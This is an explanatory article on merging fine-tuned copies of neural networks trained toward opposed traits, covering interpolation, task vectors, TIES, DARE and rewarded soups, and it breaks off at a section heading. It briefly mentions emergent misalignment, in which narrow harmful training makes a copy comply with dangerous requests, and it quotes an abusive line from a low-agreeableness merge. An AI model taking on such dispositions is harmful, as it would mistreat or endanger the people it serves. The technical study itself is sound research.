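# Merging neural network copies trained toward conflicting dispositions or values

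## What is merged, and what could come of merging opposed dispositions?

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, without further training. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model, a network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, can have billions of them. When two networks have the same layout, every weight in one has a counterpart in the other, so anyone can average the two sets of weights, add them, or subtract one from the other, and run the result as a new network. Merging needs no training data and often no special hardware, and it has spread far outside the big laboratories. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, estimates that roughly 30% of the models on a well-known public leaderboard of open language models were made directly by merging.

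Most people merge networks to combine skills that do not compete, such as writing code and speaking Japanese. A harder case is merging copies with opposed dispositions. A disposition here is a measurable tendency to respond in a certain way across many prompts, and the word implies nothing about inner experience. For example, one copy might praise every film while the other pans them all, or one might refuse dangerous requests while the other complies. A copy may comply with dangerous requests because narrow harmful training has made it broadly harmful, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The arithmetic of merging always produces a definite network, but that does not tell us how the network will behave. Similarly, when the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people with opposed intentions fusing into one, it was unclear what would become of them.

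### Base model, parents and deltas

Training starts from random weights. The training program runs the network on an example, computes a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the output is, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this a very large number of times. A language model is first trained this way on a huge body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the process from the resulting weights, but is much shorter and uses a narrower set of examples. The trained network from which the copies start is the base model, and a parent is a fine-tuned copy of it that goes into a merge.

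Subtract the base model's weights from a parent's, weight by weight, and what remains is the change that fine-tuning made. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named this difference a task vector; delta is a shorter name for the same thing. Write W for the weights of the base model, A and B for those of the two parents, and the deltas are

a = A − W and b = B − W.

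The deltas from ordinary fine-tuning are small. In the language models that Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined in *Language Models are Super Mario*, fine-tuning usually changed a weight by no more than 0.002, whereas continued pretraining on more text could soon change weights by about 0.03.

Many parents are LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters. To make one, the developer freezes the base model and trains only a compact delta, stored as two thin matrices whose product has the shape of the full weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it holds two matrices of 4,096 by 16, or 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. Multiplying the thin matrices together gives a delta like any other. Averaging the thin matrices of two adapters before multiplying does not give the average of their deltas, because the product includes cross terms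 between the parents.

### Interpolating, adding and subtracting

The simplest merge takes a weighted average of the two parents:

M = (1 − λ)A + λB.

M is the merged model and λ is the mixing weight, the second parent's share, from 0 to 1. Notation varies between papers and sometimes within one. In *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022) fine-tuned one copy of the language model GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. Their α is the negative parent's share in the introduction but the positive parent's share in the methods.

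Since A = W + a and B = W + b, the average of the parents is also the base model plus an average of the deltas, and a little algebra splits that average into two parts:

M = W + (a + b)/2 + (1 − 2λ)(a − b)/2.

The term (a + b)/2 is what the two trainings have in common, and it is present in full at every mixing weight. The other term is what differs between the parents. It shrinks as λ moves from 0 to one half, where it vanishes, and then grows again with the opposite sign. An even merge of two opposed copies therefore keeps the shared part of their training and drops the opposed part, at least as far as the weights go. In the film-review case, the shared part is film reviewing itself. Rofin and colleagues also built models by adding only the difference to the base model, W + α(A − B). The plain interpolations had higher perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is to another language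 model), and the researchers take this as a sign that those models had drifted toward the style of film reviews while the difference-only models had not.

Adding the deltas instead of averaging them keeps both parents' changes at full strength. Adding one scaled delta gives M = W + s·a, which is parent A when s = 1, and adding two gives M = W + s·a + t·b. Adding can work much better than averaging when the copies learned unrelated things. With two tasks, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) found in *TIES-Merging* that plain averaging lost about 10% of the separate parents' accuracy, while adding the deltas lost almost none. When Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of deltas from image classifiers, the merged models kept 98.9% of the parents' accuracy on average. They suspect this is because deltas from different tasks were close to orthogonal, so moving along one hardly moves the network along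 another.

The same can't be assumed for copies with opposed training. In the extreme case, b = −a, and adding both deltas to W at equal strength gives back exactly W, the weights from before either copy was trained. Real pairs fall short of this, because opposite training need not produce opposite changes in the weights. Training one copy to praise and another to scorn might move some of the same weights in opposite directions, but also change different weights in each copy.

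Subtraction uses a single parent and computes M = W − s·a. The result lies on the line from the parent through the base model, beyond the base, so Ilharco and colleagues describe negation as extrapolation. They chose the scale s by trying values on held-out data, since no formula gives it.

### Why copies of one base model can be averaged

These formulas don't guarantee that M will work. A network is not a linear function of its weights, so the midpoint between two good networks can be useless. Researchers usually check for this by measuring the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the straight line between the two sets of weights minus the average loss of the two ends. When the barrier is about zero, they call the two networks linearly mode connected, meaning that both sit in one connected region of low error.

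Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) ran the basic experiment in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained two copies of an image classifier from the same random starting weights on the same images, varying only the order of the images and the random crops and flips. Then they tested 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the finished networks' weights. For every network but the smallest, error in the middle rose to the level of random guessing. Next they trained a single network for a while before splitting it into two copies. Sharing the first 3% of training for a small network called ResNet-20, or the first 20% for the larger ResNet-50, was enough to keep the rise in error between the copies below two percentage points. Copies of one base model share much more training than that, because they split only after pretraining.

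Part of the explanation is the order of the neurons, the small units that make up each layer of a network. If the neurons within a layer are reordered and the next layer's connections are rearranged to match, the network computes exactly the same function. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and Crisostomi multiplies the counts for all the layers to get the total for a network. Two separately trained networks may therefore order similar neurons differently. If the first neuron responds to fur and the second to wheels in one network, and the reverse is true in the other, averaging gives two neurons that each respond weakly to both. Copies fine-tuned from a common base model start with their neurons in the same roles, and corresponding neurons tend to keep matching roles. These copies therefore seldom need the techniques used to realign the neurons of separately trained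 networks before averaging.

Language models follow the same pattern. Rofin and colleagues took DistilGPT-2, a small public model, and trained another network of identical layout from scratch on a large collection of web text. Every interpolation they tested between the two failed at basic language modelling, producing poor grammar and repetitive text. Song and Zheng's survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a bound under which the loss of the midpoint exceeds the average loss of the two parents by at most L/8 times the squared distance between them, where L limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. Parents trained hard in opposite directions will usually lie further apart than parents trained gently, so the bound allows a larger increase in loss when they are merged.

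Crisostomi's definition of the barrier assumes two networks that do about equally well on the same loss. Two opposed parents meet that condition for the abilities they share, such as grammar or following a conversation, but not for the trait on which their training conflicts, since what counts as an error for one counts as success for the other. A low barrier is therefore a reason to expect that the merged model can still write, but it doesn't show what the model will be disposed to write. Even the shared abilities may be at some risk. Song and Zheng cite a finding by Lubana and colleagues that no simple path of low loss joins two networks that rely on fundamentally different features.

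### TIES and DARE

Averaging is the plainest merge rule. Two others turn up constantly in the literature, and they treat a conflict between parents very differently.

Yadav and colleagues observed that averaging shrinks a change whenever the parents' deltas have opposite signs at that weight. They found such conflicts even between just two models, and even between models fine-tuned on the same task. Their merging rule, TIES, first trims each delta, keeping only the largest changes by size (the top 20% in their standard recipe) and setting the rest to zero. It then chooses a sign for each weight by adding up the surviving changes and taking the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the nonzero changes with that sign and adds the result, scaled if desired, to the base model.

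Take three weights at which both parents' changes survive the trimming and have opposite signs, and set the overall scale to 1. The figures are invented, in thousandths:

| Weight | Change in A | Change in B | Plain average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.8 | −0.6 | +0.6 | +1.8 |
| 2 | +0.4 | −1.5 | −0.55 | −1.5 |
| 3 | +1.0 | −0.9 | +0.05 | +1.0 |

At the first weight, the changes sum to +1.2, so the elected sign is plus. Only A's change has that sign, so the merged model gets all of it. At the second weight, the merged model gets all of B's change. At the third, the two opposing changes differ in size by only 0.1, so plain averaging leaves almost nothing, while TIES keeps A's full +1.0.

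With two parents, the sign vote always keeps the larger change in full and discards the smaller one at each weight where their changes have opposite signs. *SimMerge* (2026), a study of how to choose between merge rules, defines its own TIES-style rule for two models this way, with the mixing weight applied only where the signs agree. In weight space, the result is more a patchwork of the two parents than a point halfway between them.

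The patchwork can be uneven. If A had trained for longer and its changes were four times as large, they would be +7.2, +1.6 and +4.0, and A would prevail at all three weights even though nobody had given it a larger share. Trimming does not correct for this, because it keeps the same fraction of each parent's changes however big they are. Yadav and colleagues had good reason to care about signs. When they randomly flipped signs among the largest 20% or 30% of changes, performance fell steadily as they flipped more of them, while flipping the signs of the remaining small changes did little. However, they tested tasks that a single network could in principle do side by side, and with opposed dispositions it is much less clear that a sign vote has a right answer.

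Yu and colleagues introduced DARE (drop and rescale), which drops the change to each weight with probability p and multiplies the surviving changes by 1/(1 − p). If p is 0.9, about nine in ten changes are dropped and the rest become ten times larger, so the expected effect on each neuron's input stays the same. Yu and colleagues could remove 90% of the changes from fine-tuned language models, and 99% in the largest ones, with little loss of skill. Without rescaling, dropping just 30% or 40% did visible harm. The method depends on the changes being small, and it stopped working for models that had gone through further pre-training, where the changes were around 0.03.

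DARE prepares the deltas for another rule to combine. For two opposed parents and a drop rate of p = 0.9, both changes survive at only 1% of the weights, exactly one survives at 18%, and neither survives at 81%. Averaged over many random drops, however, the merged weights equal those of the plain merge, so DARE alone does not favour the larger change or remove the opposition between the parents.

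### Five possible outcomes

Suppose a grader scores answers for some trait from 0 to 1. Parent A averages 0.9, parent B averages 0.1, the base model averages 0.3, and the mixing weight is one half.

In a compromise, each response lies between those the parents would give, such as a review calling the film decent with some weak scenes. In a mixture, each response resembles one parent's or the other's, either a rave or a scathing review, and only the average lies between them. In dominance, the merged model follows one parent far more than its mixing weight would suggest, for instance by scoring 0.85 after an even merge. In cancellation, the opposed deltas offset each other and the model returns toward the base model's behaviour, here a score of 0.3.

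A merge can also break down, leaving a model that loses coherence or skill and resembles neither parent. Breakdown can affect some abilities and spare others. In *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024) merged three models derived from the open model Mistral-7B and tested the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Winogrande, a test of everyday reasoning. On GSM8K, a weighted average of the models scored 68.54, while a TIES merge scored 8.79. On Winogrande, the TIES merge scored slightly higher than the weighted average, at 79.56 against 78.08. When a merge may have broken down, its trait scores mean little until someone has checked that the model's ordinary abilities survive.

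Cancellation and dominance are easy to confuse when the base model already resembles one parent. If the base model and parent A both refuse dangerous requests, a merged model that refuses them may have kept A's disposition (dominance) or reverted to the base model's (cancellation). The first precaution is to measure the base model's behavior. It also helps to check whether the merged model has some incidental trait that A learned and the base model lacks, such as a turn of phrase.

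### What an average score hides

Researchers who merge models mostly report averages. Hu and colleagues also use an average as their baseline. They expect a merged model to score around the mean of its parents, and they define the gain from a merge as the distance from that mean. This is sensible enough for a skill, but for a disposition, a score at the parents' mean leaves the most interesting question open.

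If the parents score 0.9 and 0.1, a merged model can average 0.5 either by compromising, with every answer scoring 0.5, or by mixing, with half its answers scoring 0.9 and half 0.1. The standard deviation, the typical distance of a score from the average, distinguishes the two because it is 0 for the compromise and 0.4 for the mixture. More generally, a mixture that answers like A with probability q has an average of 0.1 + 0.8q and a standard deviation of 0.8 times the square root of q(1 − q). A researcher can therefore use the model's average to compute the standard deviation expected of a pure mixture, then compare it with the model's actual standard deviation.

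It matters where one looks for the spread, because a mixture can hide in more than one place. Here are three models that all average 0.5:

| Behaviour of the merged model | Spread over repeated answers to one prompt | Spread over the prompts' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer scores 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| On any prompt, half the answers score 0.9 and half 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Half the prompts always get 0.9, the other half always 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |

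The total variance of the scores (the square of their standard deviation) is the average variance within a prompt plus the variance between the prompts' averages, so a tester who repeats each prompt enough times can tell how much comes from each. Running each prompt only once would not distinguish the second model from the third. If a tester repeated a single prompt many times, the third model would look perfectly steady, but its score on that prompt could not be assumed to hold for the others.

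A merged model might behave like parent A throughout one conversation and like parent B throughout the next, or it might switch between them from turn to turn. Scores from isolated answers look the same in both cases, but evaluators can distinguish them by scoring each turn and comparing the spread within conversations to the spread between them. Scoring an answer as a whole can also hide switching within it. For example, a review with one glowing paragraph and one savage one may get 0.5.

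Real parent models vary too. One that averages 0.9 may range from 0.7 to 1.0, so the merged model's spread is meaningful only when compared with the parents' spreads.

In Rofin and colleagues' results, a mean sentiment score near the middle of the curve could reflect a compromise, a mixture, or a return to the neutral base model. They scored each text by weighting a classifier's probabilities that the text was negative, neutral or positive by 0, 0.5 and 1, and adding the results. A text that the classifier confidently rates neutral gets 0.5, and so does one it rates equally likely to be positive or negative. They generated 25 continuations for each prompt, enough to examine the spread, but reported the mean.

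### Averaging weights, switching between parents, and mixing outputs

Two other ways to make one system from two parent models are useful for comparison because their behaviour is easier to work out.

Random switching keeps both parents intact. At the start of each conversation, a random draw picks A with probability 1 − λ or B with probability λ, and the chosen parent writes every response, so the result is a mixture by construction. Output mixing also keeps both parents but runs them together. At each step, a language model gives every candidate for the next word a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Output mixing averages the parents' scores, converts the averages into probabilities, draws one word, appends it, and repeats. It needs two model runs per word, while a merged model needs one.

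The two procedures give different results even for a single word. Suppose that after "The film was" the only candidates are the three below, and that the parents have equal shares:

| Next word | Parent A | Parent B | Random switching | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 90% | 1% | 45.5% | 34% |
| fine | 9% | 9% | 9% | 32% |
| awful | 1% | 90% | 45.5% | 34% |

Switching leaves "fine" at 9%, while averaging the scores raises it to 32%. Averaging scores amounts to multiplying the parents' probabilities, taking the square root and rescaling, which penalises any word that either parent makes very unlikely. This kind of output mixing therefore favours words that both parents make reasonably likely, which is a step toward compromise. But "great" or "awful" still comes up about two times in three, and both parents then continue from that word, so the rest of the sentence may well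 take the same view. An answer can therefore resemble one parent's even though both had equal weight in choosing every word.

A model made by averaging weights has no second parent to switch to and no random draw between parents. It is one fixed set of weights, and any variety in its answers has to come from differences between prompts or from the random choice of words. Which of the two procedures does it resemble? Theory gives an answer when the deltas are tiny. Over a small enough region, the scores change almost in proportion to the changes in the weights:

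scores(W + d) ≈ scores(W) + J·d,

where J records how sensitive each score is to each weight. Put in the average of the two deltas for d, and the right-hand side is the average of the parents' scores. To this approximation, averaging the weights and averaging the next-word scores are the same operation, and the merged model should behave like an output mix.

Rofin and colleagues tested a closely related claim. They compared W + α(A − B) with DExperts, an existing output-mixing method that adds α times the difference between the parents' scores to the base model's scores. For α between 0 and 1, the two methods had almost identical curves for positive sentiment and for perplexity. This is good evidence that the approximation holds after very gentle fine-tuning, which here was 1,000 steps at a learning rate (the size of each nudge) of one millionth. The approximation may fail for parents that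 have moved further from the base model, and Ilharco and colleagues found that adding deltas works less well after training at higher learning rates. The curves also show only averages, so the two methods could still spread their answers differently.

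## What lies between two copies trained to opposite traits?

Rofin and colleagues provide an early, clean example of merging opposites, using film-review models trained toward positive and negative sentiment. As the positive parent's share grew, the average sentiment of the merged models' texts rose smoothly, while perplexity stayed level throughout. The researchers also gave the positive parent a share above 1 and the negative parent a share below 0. For some distance beyond the positive parent, the texts kept becoming more positive, and grammar and perplexity held steady.

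They looked beyond the averages only once, at the probabilities of the word that follows "The movie was". Each step toward the positive parent made words that lead to praise more likely and words that lead to criticism less likely, so halfway along, both kinds of word have probabilities somewhere between the two parents'. Individual reviews need not be a compromise, though, because one that opens with praise may well go on praising.

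In another test, Rofin and colleagues scaled the two deltas independently, using 20 values between −4 and 4 for each, and ran all 400 resulting models. Sentiment became more positive as the scale of the positive delta rose and that of the negative delta fell. Perplexity had a plateau near the line where the two scales are equal and opposite, which cancels whatever the deltas have in common. The trait separated cleanly from the film-review style for this pair, but one pair of GPT-2 copies doesn't show how general this is.

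### Five traits on Llama 2

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, tried five traits on a larger model, Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023. For each trait they trained two LoRA adapters of rank 32, one at each extreme:

| Trait | One parent's training text | The other parent's training text |
|---|---|---|
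| Simplicity | TinyStories, a set of very simple stories | Chapters of novels |
| Formality | Formal texts from a Yahoo Answers corpus | Informal texts from the same corpus |
| Politeness | The most polite class of a politeness dataset | The least polite class |
| Sentiment | Positive film-review sentences | Negative film-review sentences |
| Humour | Humorous image captions | Captions without humour |

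They averaged the deltas, not the thin matrices, at a range of mixing weights. Each merged model continued 1,000 story prompts three times, and a separate classifier for each trait estimated the probability that a text was simple, formal, polite, positive or humorous.

All five scores rose smoothly from one parent to the other. Politeness, formality and simplicity rose almost in a straight line, while sentiment and humour flattened out near one or both ends. Where the scores flattened, giving the other parent a small share barely changed them, which is a limited kind of dominance. The classifier could also cause the flattening, because its output can't go below 0 or above 1 and tends to cluster near those limits. Unequal training may also have contributed, since the sentiment copies went through their data 20 times and all the others once, but it can't be the whole explanation because humour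 flattened too.

Models merged between the two parents stayed fluent. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis measured each merged model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, and it was always either lower than both parents' or between them. When the mixing weight went beyond either parent, the trait scores mostly stayed predictable until the weight reached about −1 or 2. Past those points, perplexity rose sharply and the scores became erratic.

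They also controlled all five traits at once by interpolating between the two copies for each trait and then averaging the results across traits. Changing the balance for one trait moved that trait's score and mostly left the others alone. Exceptions appeared in a three-way blend of the humorous, formal and simple copies. Some copies trained for one trait also scored high on another, yet the models in the middle of the blend were the most neutral on humour and formality. Averaging can therefore dilute a trait that several copies share, presumably because each acquired it through different changes to the weights.

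### High and low copies of the Big Five

Psychologists commonly describe personality by five traits, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one trained to be high and one to be low in each trait, on 10,000 dialogues each. To measure the result, they asked the model the 44 items of a standard personality questionnaire as interview questions and had another model, GPT-4o, rate the answers from 1 to 5. On a sample of 400 answers, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.92 with those of human judges.

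The first experiment added one delta to the base model at scales from 0.1 to 2. The trait score had a correlation above 0.9 with the scale, and agreeableness ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. At scales above 1, the trait became stronger than in the fine-tuned copy. With the low-agreeableness delta at a scale of 2, the model wrote, "I'll use you to get ahead, then discard you like the trash you are". The model's scores on an instruction-following test stayed about the same.

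The correlation may not carry over to other models and traits. *Fusian* (Chen and Pan, 2026) tested the same scaling method on a newer model, Qwen3-14B, with Myers-Briggs traits in place of the Big Five. The average correlation between requested and measured intensity was 0.62. It reached 0.84 for both thinking and feeling, but was −0.15 for intuition, where requesting a higher intensity did not strengthen the trait. Chen and Pan were comparing the method with their own, and they used different data as well as different traits, so the lower figure doesn't refute the original one, but it is a good reason not to treat 0.9 as typical.

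Combining traits was harder than scaling a single trait. Sun and colleagues added five deltas at once, one per trait, each scaled by 0.1 to 0.4, because instruction-following got worse once the scales summed to more than 2. The correlation between scales and trait scores fell to about 0.58. Applying DARE before merging raised it to 0.65. TIES without DARE left it at 0.58, and on a second base model, Qwen2.5 7B, TIES cut it from 0.55 to 0.31. Describing the desired personality in the prompt gave a correlation of 0.83 on Llama, higher than any merge.

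The closest this work comes to merging opposites is an experiment with a Beethoven character. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of Llama to play historical and fictional characters, and its Beethoven was withdrawn, scoring 2.4 on extraversion. They then used DARE to add 0.6 times the character delta and 1.4 times the high-extraversion delta to the base model, and the score rose to 3.9. When they asked the original Beethoven whether he was ever shy, he said yes and recalled feeling isolated as a child. The merged model still played Beethoven but answered, "Shy? Me? I am not shy. I am a master of my craft."

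If the two effects had simply added up, the merged Beethoven would have scored about 4.9: the base model's 2.80, minus 0.24 for the character, plus 2.35 for the trait. It scored 3.9, which suggests that the character training offset part of the push toward extraversion, although effects may also stop adding up near the top of a five-point scale. Some of the other sample answers look closer to a compromise than a reversal. Hermione Granger (from the *Harry Potter* books) says that she worries a lot before the merge with the low-neuroticism delta. Afterward, she says that she doesn't get overly anxious but does think about consequences. Too few samples were published to show which kind of answer was more common.

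Sun and colleagues did not merge the high copy and the low copy of the same trait in any of these experiments. Their 32 five-trait merges cover every way of choosing either the high or the low copy for each trait. Their scaling plots run from low scores on the left to high scores on the right, but the path goes through the base model. On the left, the low copy's delta shrinks to zero, and on the right, the high copy's delta grows from zero. A straight line from the low copy to the high copy is a different route and need not pass near the base model.

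### Opposite traits are not opposite deltas

Researchers usually compare deltas by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two deltas that point the same way, 0 for deltas at right angles and −1 for exact opposites. Sun and colleagues found cosines above 0.3 across their ten deltas, so even copies trained to opposite ends of a trait had moved in somewhat similar directions overall. The high-extraversion delta, for example, was not the low-extraversion delta with its signs reversed.

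Their explanation is that all ten copies learned to hold the same sort of conversation full of personality, and that this shared learning makes up much of each delta. The paired copies of Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis fit this explanation. Most of their deltas were nearly orthogonal, but the deltas of some pairs trained to opposite ends of one trait were less so. Among the opposed pairs, the simple and complex copies had the deltas closest to orthogonal, and they were the only pair whose two copies were trained on different datasets.

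*ACLArena* (2026) shows more cleanly that shared training raises cosines, although it did not study opposed traits. The researchers trained a single model on mathematics, search, e-commerce and instruction-following in turn, so each later delta included the earlier training. The cosine between the search delta and each of the two later ones was about 0.57. After the researchers removed the earlier training from each delta, no cosine between the four remaining changes exceeded 0.004 in absolute value.

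How much do opposed parents cancel, then? Suppose the deltas a and b both have length 1, and call their cosine c. The squared length of their sum is 1 + 1 + 2c, so the midpoint delta has length

|(a + b)/2| = √((1 + c)/2),

and the part that an even merge discards has length

|(a − b)/2| = √((1 − c)/2).

| Cosine between the parents' deltas | Length of the midpoint delta | Length of the discarded part |
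|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

When the two parents' weight changes are exact opposites, with a cosine of −1, averaging the parents gives back the base model. The merge loses everything the parents learned, wanted or not.

At a cosine of 0, the merged model is still 71% as far from the base model as either parent, and it contains both parents' changes at half strength. Whether the changes offset each other in behaviour depends on what they do. For example, if one makes a model more talkative and the other makes it more reserved through quite different weights, the two effects might cancel in conversation even though the changes don't cancel in the weights.

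If the two deltas have equal length and a cosine of 0.3, an even merge lies 81% as far from the base model as each parent does. The reported cosines were above 0.3, so 81% is a minimum. The merge keeps the part common to both deltas, which accounts for 65% of each delta's squared length. It should therefore have the conversational habits that both copies picked up, but not the part of the weights that distinguishes an extravert from an introvert. Subtracting a whole delta removes these habits along with the trait.

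The same figures help explain why the five-trait merges were hard to control. If five deltas of equal length have cosines of 0.3 between them and each is added at a scale of 0.4, then along the direction of any one delta, that delta contributes 0.4 and the other four contribute 4 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48. More than half of the movement in the extraversion delta's direction therefore comes from deltas meant for other traits. Sun and colleagues credit DARE's improvement to reduced overlap between the deltas. That may be right, but DARE leaves the merged weights unchanged on average, so it isn't obvious why dropping changes at random should help so much.

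Real parents seldom have deltas of exactly the same length, and that matters most when the deltas are strongly opposed. If b points exactly opposite to a and is twice as long, an even merge lands past the base model, on B's side, by half the length of a. TIES would go further and keep all of b, because B's change is larger at every weight.

The geometry also limits what can be inferred from distance. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis found that their interpolated models were generally closer to the base model than the parents were, and said they expected this because the base model is fairly neutral on every trait. But an even merge of two equally long deltas has √((1 + c)/2) times their length, so it is closer to the base model than its parents whenever c is below 1, whatever text it produces. Extrapolating beyond the parents has the reverse effect. A mixing weight of 2 gives the delta 2b −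 a, which is √(5 − 4c) times as long as the parents' deltas, or 2.2 times at a cosine of 0 and 1.9 times at 0.3. The models of Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis started to fail at roughly that point, about twice as far from the base model as the parents.

Deltas can conflict even when nobody trained them to oppose each other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes several deltas for Llama 3.1 8B, each trained to make the model's written reasoning more faithful by a different test. The deltas for the Early Answering and Filler Token tests combined well, but adding the one for the Paraphrasing test tended to cancel the gains. The Paraphrasing delta also pointed in nearly the opposite direction along the main axis of a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. This is weaker evidence of conflict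 than the cancelled gains, because the standard form of the analysis subtracts the average vector first, which necessarily puts some vectors on opposite sides of the main axis even if the cosines between the original vectors were all positive.

Cancellation in the weights and cancellation in behaviour can be separated by experiment, and the Big Five copies would suit the purpose well. If a trait score changed in proportion to the weights, an even merge of the high and low copies would score halfway between them at any cosine. If the merge cancelled back to the base model's behaviour, it would score what the base model scores. These are the averages that Sun and colleagues measured, with the halfway point added:

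| Trait | Low copy | High copy | Halfway | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.06 | 5.00 | 3.53 | 4.24 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.02 | 4.89 | 3.46 | 3.65 |
| Extraversion | 1.95 | 4.48 | 3.22 | 2.80 |
| Agreeableness | 1.33 | 4.69 | 3.01 | 4.24 |
| Neuroticism | 2.20 | 4.38 | 3.29 | 2.57 |

Agreeableness would make the best test. Llama is already agreeable, so the merged model should score about 4.2 if the two deltas cancel, compared with 3.0 if it lands halfway between the two copies. Conscientiousness would be nearly useless because the two predictions differ by only 0.2. However, the part that the two deltas share survives the merge and might shift the score by itself. Averaging all ten deltas would give a rough estimate of that shared part, and its score could serve as a second baseline.

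### Compromise or mixture

A halfway average score would not show whether each answer was halfway. The three studies of opposed copies report only averages or correlations, not the spread of individual answers, although all three had data that could have shown it. Rofin and colleagues generated several continuations for every prompt, as did Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis, and Sun and colleagues repeated every experiment five times.

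A mixture gives a straight line if the share of texts that resemble parent B's equals λ, but a compromise, in which every text moves a little further toward B as λ rises, could give exactly the same line. The near-linear curves for politeness, formality and simplicity therefore fit both explanations equally well. The plateaus for sentiment and humour don't fit either explanation in its simplest form.

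Even the spread of scores would be hard to interpret if they came from a classifier. A classifier trained to separate polite from impolite text often gives nearly every text a probability close to 0 or 1, including texts that a person would call lukewarm. A true compromise could then look like a mixture of polite and impolite texts. Ratings on a graded scale, such as the 1-to-5 interview ratings of Sun and colleagues, would suit this question better.

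Questionnaire scores can hide the difference in another way. Chen and Pan ask a model to rate its agreement with test items from 1 to 5, where 1 and 2 earn points for one pole of a trait and 4 and 5 earn points for the other. The trait percentage is one pole's share of all the points. A rating of 3 earns nothing, so a model that answered 3 to every item, a complete compromise, would have no percentage. A score of 50% always comes from a balance of answers on both sides, and it is the same whether the model rates half the items 1 and half 5, or half 2 and half 4.

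Counting individual answers is better than averaging them. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026), which dilutes harmful copies with a benign one, reports the share of coherent answers that fall below an alignment threshold. But this share can't show how far apart the answers are, because a threshold groups mild and extreme answers together.

The most direct look at a single merged output comes from *Model of Models* (Howell, 2026), which used networks far simpler than a language model. Each had about 1,700 weights and drew one shape by mapping a position along a curve to a point on the page. A larger network generated these weights, so the small networks weren't fine-tuned copies of a base model in the usual sense. When Howell averaged the weights of two of them, the merged network drew a shape between the two, such as a rounded square from a circle and a square. Its mean squared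 error was 0.061 against the true halfway shape and 0.42 against either parent's output. To check that the merged shape wasn't a generic blob close to any halfway shape, Howell also compared it with the halfway shape of a different pair, and the error was 0.323.

That is a compromise within a single output. The parents differ in what they draw, but a network of this kind always gives the same output for the same input, so it could never draw a circle on one run and a square on the next. A language model picks its words at random, so it could mix its parents' behaviors across runs. Howell calls the result speculative, and it covers only synthetic families of shapes.

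*Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a less tidy result in an image generator. As the strength of one LoRA adapter rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the generated faces jumped toward a Marilyn-like type rather than changing gradually. The evidence is 15 images from three random starting points, one of which gave a face with mixed features at a strength of 0.5. The researchers also varied only one adapter, so the jump was between the base model's faces and the adapter's, not between two copies trained to opposite traits.

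For language, the most suggestive example comes from a different technique, activation steering, which adds a vector to the network's internal signals as it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. *PersonaManifold* (2026) steered a model in a straight line from a conflict-averse paediatrician to a combative trial lawyer and asked how it would respond to a colleague's public criticism. The halfway reply began, "I would both appreciate and challenge the criticism." The paper marked this reply as incoherent because it held two incompatible stances, and described another reply along the same line as oscillating between assertive and conciliatory.

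Such a reply contains both personas, so it is neither a compromise between them nor a mixture across answers. The researchers presented this pair as a hard case, from the 10% that departed most from a straight-line geometry, so the example doesn't show how often this happens. It also comes from steering rather than merging. But when the parents stay close to the base model, averaging their weights shifts the internal signals by roughly the average of the parents' shifts, which is much the same as steering halfway between them. A merged model could therefore produce such replies too.

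## Can averaging reconcile copies trained on competing rewards?

The opposed copies described so far learned from example texts. Developers also train models with rewards, which helps when good answers are easier to recognise than to write. The model produces an answer, a scoring program scores the whole answer, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For chat models, the scorer is usually a reward model, a separate network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Two reward models can reward conflicting behaviour. If one gives higher scores to full answers and the other to cautious ones, they will reward different amounts of detail in replies to questions about drug doses.

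A developer can train one model on a weighted sum of both rewards, but has to fix the weights before training, and every other balance takes another training run. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) proposed training one copy of the base model on each reward and averaging the copies afterwards, so that changing the mixing weight changes the balance without further training. To choose a balance, a user tests several mixing weights on sample prompts and keeps the merged model that scores best by the user's own standard. Jang and colleagues published a similar method, personalized soups, in the same year. Motyka, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025), in *Is heterogeneous model soup tasty?*, summarise it as personalised alignment through a weighted average of diverse models.

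One model usually can't maximize both rewards. At best, it lies on the Pareto front, the set of models for which raising one reward means lowering the other. Nobody knows the true front for a real network, so Rame and colleagues used joint training as a benchmark. They trained models directly on weighted sums of the rewards, keeping everything else the same, and compared their scores with those of the merged models.

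### Summaries and a simulated walker

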